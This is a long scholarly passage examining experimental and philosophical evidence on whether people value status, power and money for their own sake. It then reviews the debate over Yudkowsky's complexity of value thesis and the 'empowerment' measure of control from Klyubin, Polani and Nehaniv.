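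Anderson and colleagues test whether people want status merely as a way to belong by checking whether status still predicts well-being after adjusting for belonging, and it did. The adjustment works only if the questionnaires measure belonging well. Suppose well-being depends on belonging and not at all on status, and belonging has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them. If the questionnaire captures 70 per cent of the real variation in belonging, status will still appear to have an effect of about 0.14, because the adjustment removes only part of the effect of belonging.

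An experiment in the review avoids this problem. Researchers asked people to imagine meeting someone with either much more or much less respect, admiration and influence than they had. Those who imagined meeting the person with less felt higher in status and reported greater well-being, but did not feel more accepted. This is fairly good evidence that status affects happiness in some way other than through belonging. But the comparison included influence, so people may have enjoyed feeling powerful.

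In their review, Anderson and colleagues rightly argue that studies linking fame and money to unhappiness are weak evidence against a status motive. Those studies usually combined status with wealth, power and good looks in a single measure of success. Status might have made people happier while the other three did nothing or did harm, and the combined measure would not show it. The review's own evidence has a similar fault, since it does not separate respect from the benefits that usually come with it.

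People might also want respect because it lets them think well of themselves. In *How Does Social Status Relate to Self-Esteem and Emotion?*, Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2022) examined the link between status and self-esteem in six studies with 1,719 participants. When they raised participants' sense of their own status, self-esteem rose, and depression, anxiety and shame fell. When they raised self-esteem directly, the same three feelings fell. They conclude that status affects these feelings partly through self-esteem.

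This fits the suggestion that people seek status for the sake of self-esteem, but Mahadevan and colleagues have a different explanation. They think self-esteem works like a gauge, rising and falling with a person's status and making her more assertive when she has a good chance of winning a contest and more submissive when she doesn't. If so, people could care about their self-esteem and still want status rather than self-esteem, just as a driver who watches the fuel gauge wants fuel. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could raise people's self-esteem by some means unconnected with status and see whether they then give up less for applause. They should if self-esteem is what they are after, but they might compete even harder if it is a gauge.

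In an experiment with 567 people in ten small-scale societies, from Nicaragua to Siberia, pride closely tracked what others in the same community valued, with an average correlation of 0.66. This suggests that the link between self-regard and other people's esteem is widespread, but it could be learned, since children everywhere have plenty of chances to find out what their neighbours will reward.

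### Wanting more respect than others receive

If people want only to be respected, a group in which everyone has high status should suit them as well as one in which they alone have it. Anderson and Hildreth (2016) tested this in *Striving for superiority* with 226 undergraduates in groups of five. The students completed a personality questionnaire and an emotion-recognition test, saw invented scores for the other members, and rated one another's status. Each student then received false results that put their own status at 4 or 6 on a scale of 1 to 7, and the others' average at 4 or 6. Afterwards, the students answered questions about their mood, self-esteem and life satisfaction.

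Students were happier when their own status was high, and also when the others' status was low. Those with a status of 6 were happier if the others had 4 than if everybody had 6, although the result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). Students were no happier when everybody had 6 than when everybody had 4. Anderson and Hildreth infer that the students cared only about their status relative to others, not its absolute level.

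However, the experimenters had told the students that the ratings would decide who led the group in a later exercise. A student with a 6 among people with 4s could expect to be the leader. If everybody had the same rating, high or low, each student had about a one in five chance. Someone who cared only about leading would be happiest with a 6 among 4s, unhappiest with a 4 among 6s, and equally happy in either group with equal ratings. The experiment found this pattern, which fits a desire for control over the exercise just as well as a desire for superior respect. Repeating the experiment with a leader chosen by lot would distinguish between these desires.

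Anderson and Hildreth then asked 715 Americans online to choose between two imaginary groups. In group A, the person's status would be 5 and everyone else's would average 6. In group B, everyone else's would average 4 and the person's own would be between 3.33 and 5. Each person saw only one value from that range.

| Own status in group B | Concern for relative status needed to be indifferent | Share who chose B |
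|---|---|---|
| 5.00 | 0.00 | 75% |
| 4.75 | 0.13 | 66% |
| 4.50 | 0.26 | 64% |
| 4.08 | 0.50 | 53% |
| 3.67 | 0.76 | 44% |
| 3.50 | 0.88 | 31% |
| 3.33 | 1.00 | 27% |

The middle column gives a number γ, which is 0 for someone who cares only about her absolute status and 1 for someone who cares only about how it compares with the others'. If she is indifferent between the two groups, then

γ = ln(own status in B / own status in A) / ln(others' status in B / others' status in A).

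For example, someone who would accept a fall from 5 to 4.08, but no lower, if the others fell from 6 to 4 has a γ of about 0.5. Anderson and Hildreth estimate an average γ of 0.52 from all the answers, so people seem to have cared about relative and absolute status roughly equally.

This estimate depends heavily on the last row. The calculation assigns a γ of 1 to the 27 per cent who chose B there, and they contribute more than half of the 0.52. But 3.33 is the same fraction of 4 as 5 is of 6, so by this measure group B offered them less absolute status and no gain in relative status. They may have been thinking of the gap between themselves and the others, which shrinks from 1 to 0.67, or they may have chosen without much thought.

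The survey also did not separate status from influence. Respondents read that groups tend to follow the wishes of people with high status and ignore those of people with low status. Getting one's way in such a group depends on having more status than others, so a person who wanted only to get her way would also care about relative status. Even so, the results make it doubtful that people want respect the way they want warmth, which one person can have without anyone else having less.

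### The price of a decision

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured what a right to decide is worth apart from the money it brings, using a game for two people, a principal and an agent. Whoever holds the right chooses a project that affects what both earn, and how much effort to put into making it succeed. The principal starts with the right and states the minimum effort the agent must promise before she will hand it over. The agent names an effort without seeing her minimum, and he gets the right only if his effort meets it. It is therefore in her interest to state the exact effort at which she would be indifferent between deciding herself and letting him decide.

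Each option amounts to a lottery with a known chance of a known sum. Later, the experimenters offer her the same two lotteries with no decision attached and find out what sum she would accept in place of each. Suppose she values the lottery from keeping control at 100 points and the lottery from handing it over at 117. In the game she treated the two as equally good, so deciding for herself must have been worth 17 points to her. Her attitude to risk doesn't matter, because it affects both valuations.

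On average, participants valued the lottery they would have had without control 16.7 per cent more than the one they had with it. Bartling and colleagues report that the large majority of them placed some value on the right to decide beyond what it earned them. They suggest that this may help explain why managers value power and why some people prefer to be self-employed.

David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler (2014) found something similar with a quiz. Participants chose whether to bet on themselves or on a partner to answer a question correctly. They should have bet on themselves 56 per cent of the time, based on their own estimates of who was more likely to be right, but they did so 65 per cent of the time. The average participant gave up between 8 and 15 per cent of expected earnings to keep control. Overconfidence alone does not explain the choice, because participants stated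 their estimates separately.

Both experiments remove the money that control brings, but they don't separate the other reasons for wanting control. When Ruth decides something for herself and a colleague, she determines her own outcome, determines his, and prevents him from determining hers. Only determining his outcome is power over somebody else. Claudia Neri and Hendrik Rommeswinkel designed an experiment to measure how much people value each of the three. They concluded that people value decision rights mainly because they dislike others interfering in their outcomes, and they found no clear preference for power over other people.

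A later experiment gave the decision right to teams instead of individuals. Teams that agreed easily valued it much less than individuals did, and often placed no detectable value on it, while teams that quarrelled valued it very highly. If people wanted control for its own sake, it is not obvious why agreeing with their partners should make it less attractive. Members of a harmonious team may not feel that the decision is their own. Or they may have found that sharing a decision does them no harm, and so no longer fear letting others decide.

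Elena Pikulina and Chloe Tergiman (2020), in *Preferences for power*, tested whether people want power over others for its own sake. In their game, people could accept less money in exchange for deciding how much another person would earn. The power brought them no other benefit, and the other person had no say in the amount. A substantial minority accepted the lower payment. People valued the power more when they had more discretion over the other person's earnings.

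Somebody who gives up money for such power might want it for the sake of the result, out of generosity, spite or fairness. Pikulina and Tergiman argue that neither preferences about how much the other person earned nor confusion accounts for the choices. If they are right, their experiment comes closer than the others to showing that some people want power over other people for its own sake. The participants may still have liked mattering to a stranger, which could be a want for significance or attention. The experiment also does not explain why most people did not pay.

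### Power as freedom from others

Joris Lammers, Janka Stoker, Floor Rink and Adam Galinsky (2016) gave people one of the things power might be wanted for, rather than removing what power brings, and observed whether they still wanted power. They distinguished between influence over other people and autonomy, or freedom from other people's influence, both of which a powerful position can provide. Ruth's promotion would offer both, since she could write her colleagues' rota and nobody else would write hers.

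Lammers and colleagues conclude from nine studies that the desire for power largely reflects a need for autonomy. People wanted power more when they experienced it as autonomy, but not when they experienced it as influence. Of the two, only gaining autonomy reduced their desire for power.

This is a sharper test of whether one want derives from another than any of the experiments in which people pay. In a removal test, the experimenter has to remove every other benefit, and a critic can always name one that she missed. Lammers and colleagues needed only one plausible deeper want that they could satisfy another way. If Ruth wants the headship so that nobody can rearrange her week, a binding promise about her hours should make the headship less attractive, even though the job would still bring money, respect and control of the department. If she wants the control itself, the promise should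 make little difference.

Giving people autonomy reduced their desire for power, but giving them influence, which people also like to have, did not. A general feeling of contentment, which might make people want less of everything else for a while, would therefore not explain the effect of autonomy.

The finding about influence is weaker evidence that nobody wants influence for its own sake. Mill's miser does not want less money after receiving some, and a person who loves influence might likewise want more after getting some. Lammers and colleagues can explain much of the desire for power as a desire for autonomy, but that doesn't show that nothing else lies behind it. They also relied largely on what people said they wanted, often in imagined jobs. The next step would be to give people real autonomy, such as a guarantee that nobody could change their earnings, and then measure how much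 they would pay for power in Pikulina and Tergiman's game.

Both sets of results could be true, even though they look contradictory. Suppose a quarter of people want power over others for its own sake and the rest want to be left alone. On average, a desire for power would be linked mainly to a desire for autonomy, as Lammers and colleagues found, but a minority would still pay to decide a stranger's earnings. Neri and Rommeswinkel's results also fit this explanation, since a taste that only some people have can disappear in an average. Most people, then, probably want power over others for its own sake less than it appears, though they may well want independence from others for its own sake. Autonomy, unlike power, is one of the three needs in Deci and Ryan's self-determination theory.

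### Money as a tool and as a drug

Money is harder to test in this way, because money that can't buy anything is just coloured paper. Stephen Lea and Paul Webley (2006), in *Money as tool, money as drug*, therefore compared two theories with what psychologists and economists already knew about how people treat money. According to the tool theory, people want money only because they can exchange it for other things. According to the drug theory, money also acts like nicotine, which stimulates mechanisms in the brain without providing the benefits for which they evolved. Lea and Webley suggest that money stimulates two human instincts in this way, one for trading and one for playing with objects.

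They accept that money is a tool, but argue that this cannot be the whole explanation. People resist new coins and notes that are worth the same as the old ones. They also judge wages and prices more by the number on them than by what the money will buy. Suppose Ruth would rather get a 2 per cent pay rise while prices go up by 4 per cent than take a 2 per cent pay cut while prices stay the same. She can buy about 2 per cent less in either case, so if she saw money purely as a tool, she should hardly care which she got. People also think cash is a rude present for some occasions, even though the recipient could spend it on whatever he liked best.

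This evidence shows that people do not always use money sensibly, but they may still value it only as a tool. Ruth may look at the number on her payslip because it is usually a good guide to what she can buy, and forget to adjust for inflation. A dinner guest who leaves £40 on the table offends his hosts by treating them like a restaurant, which hardly suggests that they love money for itself. Misers and people who work far beyond any need are better cases for the drug theory, but Hobbes would explain their behaviour by fear of the future.

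In one of the replies published with Lea and Webley's paper, the psychiatrist George Ainslie argued that the "drug" value of money is an ordinary example of how all non-instrumental value works. If so, calling money a drug does little to explain why people want it. People also enjoy music and football results without gaining anything else from them, and we would not usually call these pleasures counterfeit. Whether a person's desire for money is a malfunction is also a separate question from whether it is terminal.

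*Overearning* (Christopher Hsee and colleagues, 2013) tested whether people would accumulate something less useful than money. Participants could relax to pleasant music or interrupt it with an unpleasant noise to earn chocolates. They could eat the chocolates there but could not take any home. Those who could earn at a high rate still earned more than twice as many as they ate. They could not have been saving for an emergency, so Hobbes's explanation does not apply.

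But they probably didn't want uneaten chocolate for its own sake. They seem to have kept earning until they were tired of it, without asking how much was enough. When the researchers limited earnings, people earned less and were happier. People may sometimes pursue wealth in the same way, following a rule of thumb that served them well when they rarely had too much of anything. If so, a rich man who keeps earning for this reason doesn't want the money for its own sake or as a means to something else.

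Some evidence in the review by Anderson and colleagues suggests that people want money partly for the rank it gives them. Studies in England, Denmark and the United States have found that people are happier when they earn more than others in their area. The areas ranged from Danish neighbourhoods of about 200 households to whole American states. Losing a job also reduces people's happiness less when many people around them are out of work. If people wanted money only for what it buys, their happiness should not depend on what their neighbours earn. However, rich neighbours can drive up rents, and unemployed people may find more company where unemployment is common, so rank is not the only possible explanation.

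### What brain scans can show

In 2008 two teams reported that status affects some of the same parts of the brain as money. Keise Izuma and colleagues scanned 19 people while they gambled for money, and again while they read what strangers supposedly thought of them. Winning money and reading good opinions of themselves both increased activity in the striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to many kinds of reward.

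Caroline Zink and colleagues scanned 72 people while they played a computer game for money. The players believed that others were playing in nearby rooms, and they occasionally saw the picture and rank of a better or worse player. The others' scores did not affect a player's earnings, and the experimenters told the players to ignore them. But the ventral striatum responded to a possible rise or fall in rank about as strongly as it did to money.

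The second experiment removed the financial benefit of rank, so it somewhat supports the claim that people care about rank even when it pays nothing. It is weaker evidence than a choice in which people give something up for rank. The striatum also responds to surprising or important events, and the players may simply have found it hard to ignore how they were doing.

Neither scan can show that the want for status is innate, because money also activates the striatum and nobody is born wanting money. Experiments on monkeys in the 1990s show how a learned reward can come to resemble an unlearned one. Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded from brain cells that release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning about rewards. At first the cells fired when a monkey received juice. After a light had repeatedly appeared before the juice, they fired at the light instead. Someone who measured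 only the trained monkey's response to the light might have mistaken it for an innate one.

A smile or a compliment could affect an adult as the light affected the monkey. Bernd Weber and colleagues illustrated this kind of effect with money in 2009, when they gave people prizes that differed in face value but would buy the same goods. A part of the brain that helps people value things responded more to the larger numbers. This response must be learned, since the number on a banknote means nothing to an infant, but it appeared in an area that also responds to other rewards.

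For the same reason, the scans do not support the idea that a single underlying want explains why people want both status and money. People trade all kinds of goods against one another, so the brain presumably needs a common way to compare them. It could use the same method to compare things people want for unrelated reasons.

### The evidence for each good

The experiments offer some evidence that people want status, power and money for their own sake, but the evidence is uneven, and there is still a serious case that people want each one as a means to something else.

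| Good | Best evidence that people want it for its own sake | Strongest remaining instrumental explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Huberman and colleagues' students gave up expected winnings for applause; some of Charness and colleagues' participants paid for a better rank that earned them nothing | People want to be liked or to think well of themselves; outside the laboratory, respect also brings influence and help |
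| Power | A minority in Pikulina and Tergiman's game accepted less money to decide what a stranger earned | Most people want power because it protects them from other people's control, as Lammers and colleagues found |
| Money | Misers, and people who work far beyond any need, which Lea and Webley explain by the drug theory | Money provides security against unknown future needs, and rank among neighbours |

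## The complexity of value thesis and its first critics, 2007 to 2018

The experiments do not settle whether people want status, power and money for their own sake or for the sake of something else. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued since 2007 that attempts to reduce one human value to another usually fail, and that we should expect them to. This is the complexity of value thesis, the claim that what people care about can't be reduced to one or a few simple rules. The thesis could be true even if people wanted status only as a means to friendship, since many other values would remain. But Yudkowsky's arguments for it are reasons to doubt any proposed reduction, including that one.

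### Long lists and short programs

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have very low complexity, because a one-line program can print "01" half a million times. If someone records a million coin tosses as 1s and 0s, almost certainly no program much shorter than the list can produce it. The first million digits of pi look just as irregular as the coin tosses, but a program of a few lines can calculate them. So a thing can look complicated and still have a short description that nobody has noticed yet. Finding one proves that the thing is simple, but there is no general method for proving that none exists.

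People who derive many wants from a single drive are trying to do for human values what that program does for pi. In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky (2016) claims only that no short description we could actually use states directly what humans value. A fairly simple program might in principle find human values by re-running evolution billions of times until something like humanity appeared, but he excludes it because nobody could run it and because it would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species on the way. He also excludes indirect instructions such as "find out what people want and do that", which are short only because they leave the details for someone else to fill in.

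### Instructions for a powerful machine

Yudkowsky worried about how to give a goal to a machine much more capable than its makers. He thinks a highly intelligent machine can have any goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Well-meaning programmers could easily avoid giving it a bad goal if a good one took only a few lines to write, but they would have much more trouble if they had to get a very long description right.

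In Yudkowsky's example, the programmers ask the machine for worthwhile happiness, and it first suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After they correct it, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person living in a simulation. The programmers explain that the person's relationships have to be real, and the machine asks what makes a relationship good. Each of their answers adds something the machine could not have worked out from the earlier ones.

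Yudkowsky contrasts this with factual reasoning, which he thinks has a simple core of preferring hypotheses that are simpler and that fit the evidence. While looking for fruit and avoiding snakes, our ancestors evolved enough of that core for their descendants to discover general relativity. If values have no such core, a machine that behaves well on many moral problems may still go wrong on one unlike them.

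Arbital, a website for explaining technical ideas, carried a copy of the same article, *Complexity of value*. In a comment there, one reader doubted that the thesis makes much practical difference. The reader argued that even if all humans were certain they wanted only as much diamond as possible, they would not be ready to commit a machine irrevocably to one definition of that goal. The reply was that the difficulty also affects modest orders, such as painting every car pink without filling the galaxies with pink cars. The reader may be right about the practical question, but the objection does not address the claim about human values.

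### Three claims in one

The first of the thesis's three parts, which Yudkowsky calls intrinsic complexity, is that human values consist of many independent facts that no simple rule generates, as the conversation about happiness suggests. The second, incompressibility, is that attempts to reduce these values to an elegant principle fail, and that no simple instruction would happen to produce good results either. His examples of failed reductions are Jeremy Bentham's, to pleasure, and Jürgen Schmidhuber's, to finding shorter descriptions of sensory data.

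Yudkowsky admits that he cannot refute every possible reduction in advance, and offers a counting argument instead. There are 256¹⁰⁰⁰ different files of 1,000 bytes but only about 256⁹⁹⁰ programs of 990 bytes or fewer, and each program produces at most one file. So fewer than one file in a trillion trillion has a program even 10 bytes shorter than itself. (Yudkowsky gives the more cautious figure of one in 1,024.)

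This is correct for files chosen at random. But ordinary software can greatly compress most novels and tables of planetary positions, because the people and planets behind them follow regular patterns. The counting argument therefore supports incompressibility only if human values are more like a random file than a table of planetary positions, which someone who believes in a single underlying drive will deny.

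The third part, fragility, is the claim that a small error in the description would destroy most of the value. If a machine had 950 of the 1,000 bytes needed to specify worthwhile happiness, it might produce none of it rather than 95 per cent, if the missing 50 bytes contained the requirement that someone be conscious to enjoy it. In 2009 Yudkowsky gave boredom as another example. A mind with nearly every human value, but no wish for variety, might find one excellent experience and repeat it for ever.

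Values could be incompressible without being fragile. A list of fifty unrelated groceries has no short summary, but a shopper who loses one line can still buy the other forty-nine items. The combination of a safe also has no short summary, and forgetting one digit is enough to keep the safe shut. Consciousness seems to be like one of those digits, since a world without it would contain nobody for whom anything could go well. It is less clear that status is like this. If the programmers left respect out of their description of values, the machine might create a world in which people had friends, music and discoveries but nobody admired anybody. That world might seem cold to us, but it is hard to believe it would be worth nothing.

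### How one criterion left many wants

In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky explains how human values became complex. Natural selection selects genes only by how many copies they leave, yet it did not produce people who care only about copying their genes. Such people would have sex only to reproduce, and would give up sweets as soon as sweets reduced their chances of reproducing.

His explanation is that for millions of years animals could learn from rewards but could not plan far ahead. They could not foresee that a youngster who ate fatty food now would live through the winter, but they could enjoy the taste of fat. Selection therefore attached rewards to things that an animal could get soon by its own behaviour and that tended to lead to offspring later. When our ancestors began to plan, they planned how to get more of these rewards. Selection could not then rebuild the brain around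 the single aim of reproduction, because that would have taken a great many changes at once. People could not have found the aim for themselves, because nobody had the idea of natural selection until about two centuries ago. Selection for reproduction alone therefore left people with many separate wants, which he called "a thousand shards of desire".

This resembles Samuelson and Swinkels's argument that likings make up for missing knowledge, but Yudkowsky emphasizes history more. Even if planners would now do better without separate likings, they inherited brains that already had them.

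*Thou Art Godshatter* lists forming strong alliances and scaring off competitors, alongside eating and building nests, among the things that came to be rewarding. It also mentions that people seek social status, but it does not mention money. Yudkowsky gives no evidence that each of these activities has its own innate reward. His argument makes it likely that selection left people with more than one innate drive, but it doesn't establish how many. Animals that learn from rewards also acquire new wants, as Wolfe's chimpanzees did when they learned to work for poker chips. A person whose brain rewarded food, warmth and approval might learn to want a title, political allies and a large house. The desire for status could therefore be an innate drive or something people learn from another one.

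### Looking for a better route

Yudkowsky quotes William Frankena's 1973 list to suggest how many things people value for their own sake. The list includes friendship, cooperation, power and esteem, but not wealth. In *Ethics*, Frankena says that money and material goods are good only as means, "except for the miser". He exempts works of art and natural beauty, but finds it hard to see what value money, cars or even paintings could have if nobody enjoyed the experiences they made possible.

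Yudkowsky presents the entries as things that many people and cultures seem to value for their own sake, not as a list of what is good in itself. Some entries might be means to others, so the length of the list proves little, and he needs a way to tell whether one entry reduces to another.

To test whether people want freedom only because it makes them happy, Yudkowsky suggests looking for other ways to produce happiness that might work even better. A little more freedom often makes people a little happier, but a very powerful agent that cared only about happiness would not bother with freedom. It would create a large number of brains and set each of them to maximum happiness. Most people would not want that, so they seem to want freedom for something besides happiness.

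We can use the same method to test any claim that a person wants A only for the sake of B:

1. Find a way to get B that works better than A and does not include A.
2. Suppose the person knows that it works.
3. If she wants A only for B, she should take the better route and lose interest in A.
4. If she still wants A, she wants it at least partly for something other than B.

In this test, the person can get more B in another way, though A may still lead to B, whereas in the removal test A stops leading to B. Lammers and colleagues did something similar when they gave people autonomy and found that the participants then wanted power less.

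The result is clearest for money. Suppose a shop offers to give Ruth anything she asks for until she dies, on condition that she never owns money again. If she trusts the shop, she will probably accept. She might miss being richer than her neighbours, but that would mean she wants money partly for rank. Only a miser would refuse because he wanted the money itself.

The test also counts fairly clearly against the claim that people want status only to attract mates. A man who wanted fame only for this reason should lose interest in it if a matchmaker introduced him to the partner he wanted and she agreed to marry him. Yet happily married people, and elderly widows who have given up looking for a partner, often care a good deal about whether others respect them. Attracting mates may still be part of why the desire for status evolved.

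The test is harder to apply to safety. Ruth might receive a guaranteed income, medical care and police protection for life if she takes a job with no rank. The kings in *Leviathan* who wanted admiration after securing their power suggest that she would still want respect. But no guarantee is certain to last, and it is hard to imagine fully believing in one. If she hesitates, she may simply doubt that she would be safe.

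Intuition does not settle whether people in general want status only for the happiness it brings. Suppose Ruth could take a drug that would keep her happy for life, but nobody would ever respect her again. Many people would refuse, but they might also refuse a happiness drug that took away only their interest in the truth. They may want their happiness to come from real events, so their refusal does not show that they would miss respect in particular. A more realistic choice is between the headship and an ordinary life with close friends, a garden and interesting work that nobody admires. If they knew the ordinary life would make them happier, some people would take it and forget the headship, but others would still want the headship.

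Someone who keeps wanting status may still want it for some third thing that the better route did not provide. To rule this out, we would have to repeat the test for every proposed end, and perhaps supply all of them at once. The test also covers only what a person wants as a means now. Mill's miser would refuse the shop's offer, although his desire for money is not basic. The test therefore cannot refute a theory in which a single drive first leads people to want several things, which they then come to want for their own sake.

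### Complex values and simple futures

The computer engineer Wei Dai agreed in 2010 that human values are complex, but questioned whether satisfying them would lead to a complex outcome. *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* describes an alien with all the values of a typical person and one more, a far stronger wish to fill the universe with matter that does nothing but experience pleasure. While he cannot do this, he behaves much like everybody else. But if he gave his values to a sufficiently powerful machine, it would make the universe very simple, even though his values are no simpler than ours.

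Dai suspects that people may resemble this alien. A galaxy's resources would more than satisfy most human wants, and the few wants that could use more would then shape the future. The need to belong would soon stop mattering if, as Baumeister and Leary think, a few close relationships are enough to satisfy it. A competitive person may never have enough status, but extra resources do not help, because a richer group still has only one top place.

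Dai's argument assumes that we can add the benefits of satisfying different wants. Suppose friendship contributes at most 100 units to a person's life, and land contributes one unit per acre without limit. If she owns a million acres, losing all her friends reduces the total by about 0.01 per cent. But if the contributions multiply, so that land is worth nothing to her without friends, she loses everything. Dai acknowledges that a description of human values would have to keep any value whose contribution multiplies with the others. Whether values are fragile also depends on whether their contributions add or multiply.

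Dai adds in an aside that simple values need not lead to simple outcomes. This point is more useful for judging proposals about status than his main argument is. If people wanted nothing but admiration, they might study chess in one town, fast in another and fight duels in a third. An observer who listed a separate value for each activity would count three values where there was only one. The variety of things people pursue is therefore weak evidence that they have many separate values.

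### What people would keep on reflection

In 2011 Dai raised a more basic doubt. If a person's values are the ones she would endorse after careful thought, Yudkowsky's evolutionary argument shows only that her motives are complex, and she might decide that many of them are mere behaviour rather than values. Dai considered his own tendency to get bored and could find no clear reason to make it a value. In his view, an impulse becomes a value only if the person finds a reason to adopt it, so she needs no special reason to leave it out. Ruth might leave out her craving for respect from people she thinks little of.

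Vladimir Nesov, another participant in the discussion, replied that Dai had put the burden of proof in the wrong place. He argued that we should assume human values are complex unless we find strong evidence that they are simple, because very few of the values a mind could have are simple. Human brains hold a vast amount of detail, and nobody built them around a clear goal, so Nesov saw no reason to expect all this detail to fit into a short summary. He compared that expectation to expecting the air in a room to gather in one corner and arrange itself in a regular grid.

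Dai answered that some of the detail is clearly irrelevant. For example, a person with Tourette syndrome who swears involuntarily doesn't necessarily value swearing. Dai thought Nesov still had to show that much of the remaining detail matters, even for people who would discard it if they could, which seems a fair demand. Nesov's argument has the same weakness as the one about random files, since reflection is not random. People who reflect look for reasons and try to resolve conflicts between their wants, so they might well end up with fewer values than they started with.

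Some wants are likely to survive, however. Another participant pointed out that a desire to protect loved ones, or to have varied experiences, gives a person a reason to keep that desire. The outcome may also depend on whether she starts out liking simple theories, which would lead her to welcome simplifying her values, or distrusting them, which would lead her to guard against it. Even a single principle may not have a short description. A person who decides to value only pleasure still has to say what counts as pleasure, how to compare different pleasures and whether to care about the total or the average.

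People may be especially reluctant to admit that they want status. Others often think less of someone who openly wants to be admired, so even a person who badly wants status has a reason to deny it to them.

### Is status one value, several or the only one left?

The same difficulty arose in another discussion on LessWrong, the online forum where Dai and Nesov had debated. One contributor claimed to use status only as a means to other things, and guessed that at least 90 per cent of other people valued it for its own sake. Several readers pointed out that this claim would look like a bid for status, because many members admired indifference to status.

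Others tried to work out what evidence would show that most people want status for its own sake. One suggested people's willingness to spend money on status. The reply was that people also give up status for money. Both are useful for many purposes, so a person might exchange one for the other whenever the terms were good, without wanting either for its own sake. This is a good objection to evidence from everyday life, but it has less force against Huberman and colleagues' card game, because the winners could not exchange their applause for anything.

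Another participant doubted that status was a value at all. On this view, "status" is a name for several things that people care about, such as receiving praise, being useful, delegating tedious work and being able to choose their sexual partners. If so, a full list of human values would be longer, because it would replace status with a separate entry for each of these wants. The experiments do not rule this out, since many of them do not separate respect from influence or from being liked.

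In 2018 David Manheim argued that human values were once simple, and that our ancestors' basic desires were for food, fighting and sex. Most people now have enough food, so they develop complicated preferences about flavour. Fighting over resources has turned into competition for status, and contraception and pornography have let people pursue sexual variety without reproducing. Manheim thought that people keep trying to improve their lives after meeting their basic wants, but that what they then pursue is largely a matter of chance. One commenter compared this to a radio receiver that has found its station and keeps adjusting to the noise around the signal. Manheim worried that people would find more to disagree about as their needs were met.

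His account fits food better than status. If Henrich and Gil-White are right about how prestige evolved, people deferred to those they admired long before most people had plenty to eat. Another commenter observed that hunter-gatherers still want happiness, meaning and the approval of others, much as people in rich countries do.

Another reply to Manheim was that what remains after people satisfy their material wants is mostly a desire for rank rather than noise, and that this desire is as basic and universal as the desire for food. On this view, people have one simple value, status, and pursue it wherever they can get it. Manheim doubted that this could explain tastes in food or sex. He also stressed that chance partly determines what brings prestige, so one person tries to become the best tennis player and another the most cited researcher.

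He hoped that most people could find some field in which they ranked highly. A critic pointed out that dividing one contest into many can help if people care about different contests, but not by itself, since each contest still has losers. Suppose Alan gains 3 units from winning at tennis and loses 3 from losing, while chess matters to him a third as much. For Beth, the values of the two games are reversed. If Alan wins at tennis and Beth wins at chess, each of them gains 3 and loses 1, so both are better off. If both contests mattered equally to both of them, their gains and losses would cancel out.

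If the reply to Manheim is right, much of the variety he noticed comes from people's circumstances, not their values. In the expected-utility formula, U could contain a single term for status, while P(O | A) would reflect what each group admires. We can use the better-route test to check this for a particular pursuit. A tennis player who wanted only status would switch to chess if it brought her more admiration for the same effort. Some ambitious people change fields for this reason, but some tennis players would keep playing even if no one were watching. Even those who would switch still want food, friends and rest. The reply may therefore reduce many ambitions to a want for status, but it does not reduce status to anything else.

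## The attempt to derive status and wealth from a drive for control

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, proposed that status and money both give their holder control. They were looking for one rule that could guide any animal, whatever its body or surroundings. They mention three guides that work only for particular creatures: the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group and the money in a person's bank account. Each gives the creature more options. Sugar lets the bacterium live longer and reach more places, rank gives the chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money lets its owner do more things.

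Klyubin and colleagues also drew on the board game Othello, in which strategy improved greatly once players noticed the value of mobility, the number of moves open to them. They hypothesized that an animal does well if it acts as though it were trying to keep its options open. Hobbes had already called riches, reputation and friends forms of power, but he had no common unit for them. Klyubin and colleagues offered one, which they called empowerment.

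### Measuring control

Suppose a woman takes a few steps across a room, and a friend who sees only where she ends up tries to work out which steps she took. If her steps make no difference to where she ends up, he learns nothing. If she can reliably reach many different places, he can learn a lot. Empowerment is the most he could learn on average, in bits, if she chose her steps so as to tell him as much as possible. Engineers use the same quantity, channel capacity, for the most information that a telephone line can carry. The formula is

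E = max Σ p(a) × p(s | a) × log₂ [p(s | a) / p(s)], summed over every a and s.

Here a is a sequence of n actions and s is a state she might be in n steps later. The probability of s after a is p(s | a), which depends on how the world works. She would choose each sequence with probability p(a) and end up in s with overall probability p(s). "Max" means we use whichever p(a) makes the sum largest. One bit is a reliable choice between two results, and each further bit doubles the number of results. When each sequence can lead to only one state, the formula reduces to log₂ of the number of different states she can reach.

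*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, which the three also published in 2005, applies the formula to an agent on a square grid. At each step, it can move to one of the four adjacent squares or stay put. Two steps allow 25 sequences, but in open space they lead to only 13 squares, because some sequences end on the same square, such as going left then right and staying put twice. The agent's empowerment is therefore log₂ 13, or about 3.7 bits. At the dead end of a corridor, it can reach only three squares in two steps, which gives about 1.6 bits, so an agent that followed the rule would leave the corridor.

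Unpredictable results add little to empowerment. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) uses the example of slippery ice, where an agent might end up on any of several squares but cannot control which. If all its actions give the same chances, its empowerment is zero. If it can choose between two doors that each lead to the intended room nine times in ten and to the other room otherwise, its empowerment is about 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit if the doors were fully reliable. By the same reasoning, a lottery ticket adds many possible futures to a person's life but hardly any control over which one she gets.

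### What an ally adds

Klyubin and colleagues also put a box on the grid. If the agent can push it, five-step empowerment rises from 5.93 bits in open space to as much as 7.79 near the box, because the agent can also decide where the box ends up. It can bring about roughly 220 arrangements instead of 61. A box that won't move lowers empowerment slightly by blocking the agent's way.

An ally can have a similar effect from a distance. Suppose the woman at the dead end has a friend elsewhere who will light a lamp if she calls, and calling takes one step. In two steps she can still reach any of the three squares with the lamp unlit. She can also call and then stay or move one square, which adds two states with the lamp lit. Having five states instead of three raises her empowerment from 1.6 bits to 2.3. In open space, the same friend would raise the number of states from 13 to 18, and her empowerment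 from 3.7 bits to 4.2. By this measure, a friend adds more to someone who can do little alone. But he has to act on request, because he would add nothing if he lit the lamp whenever he felt like it, whether or not she called.

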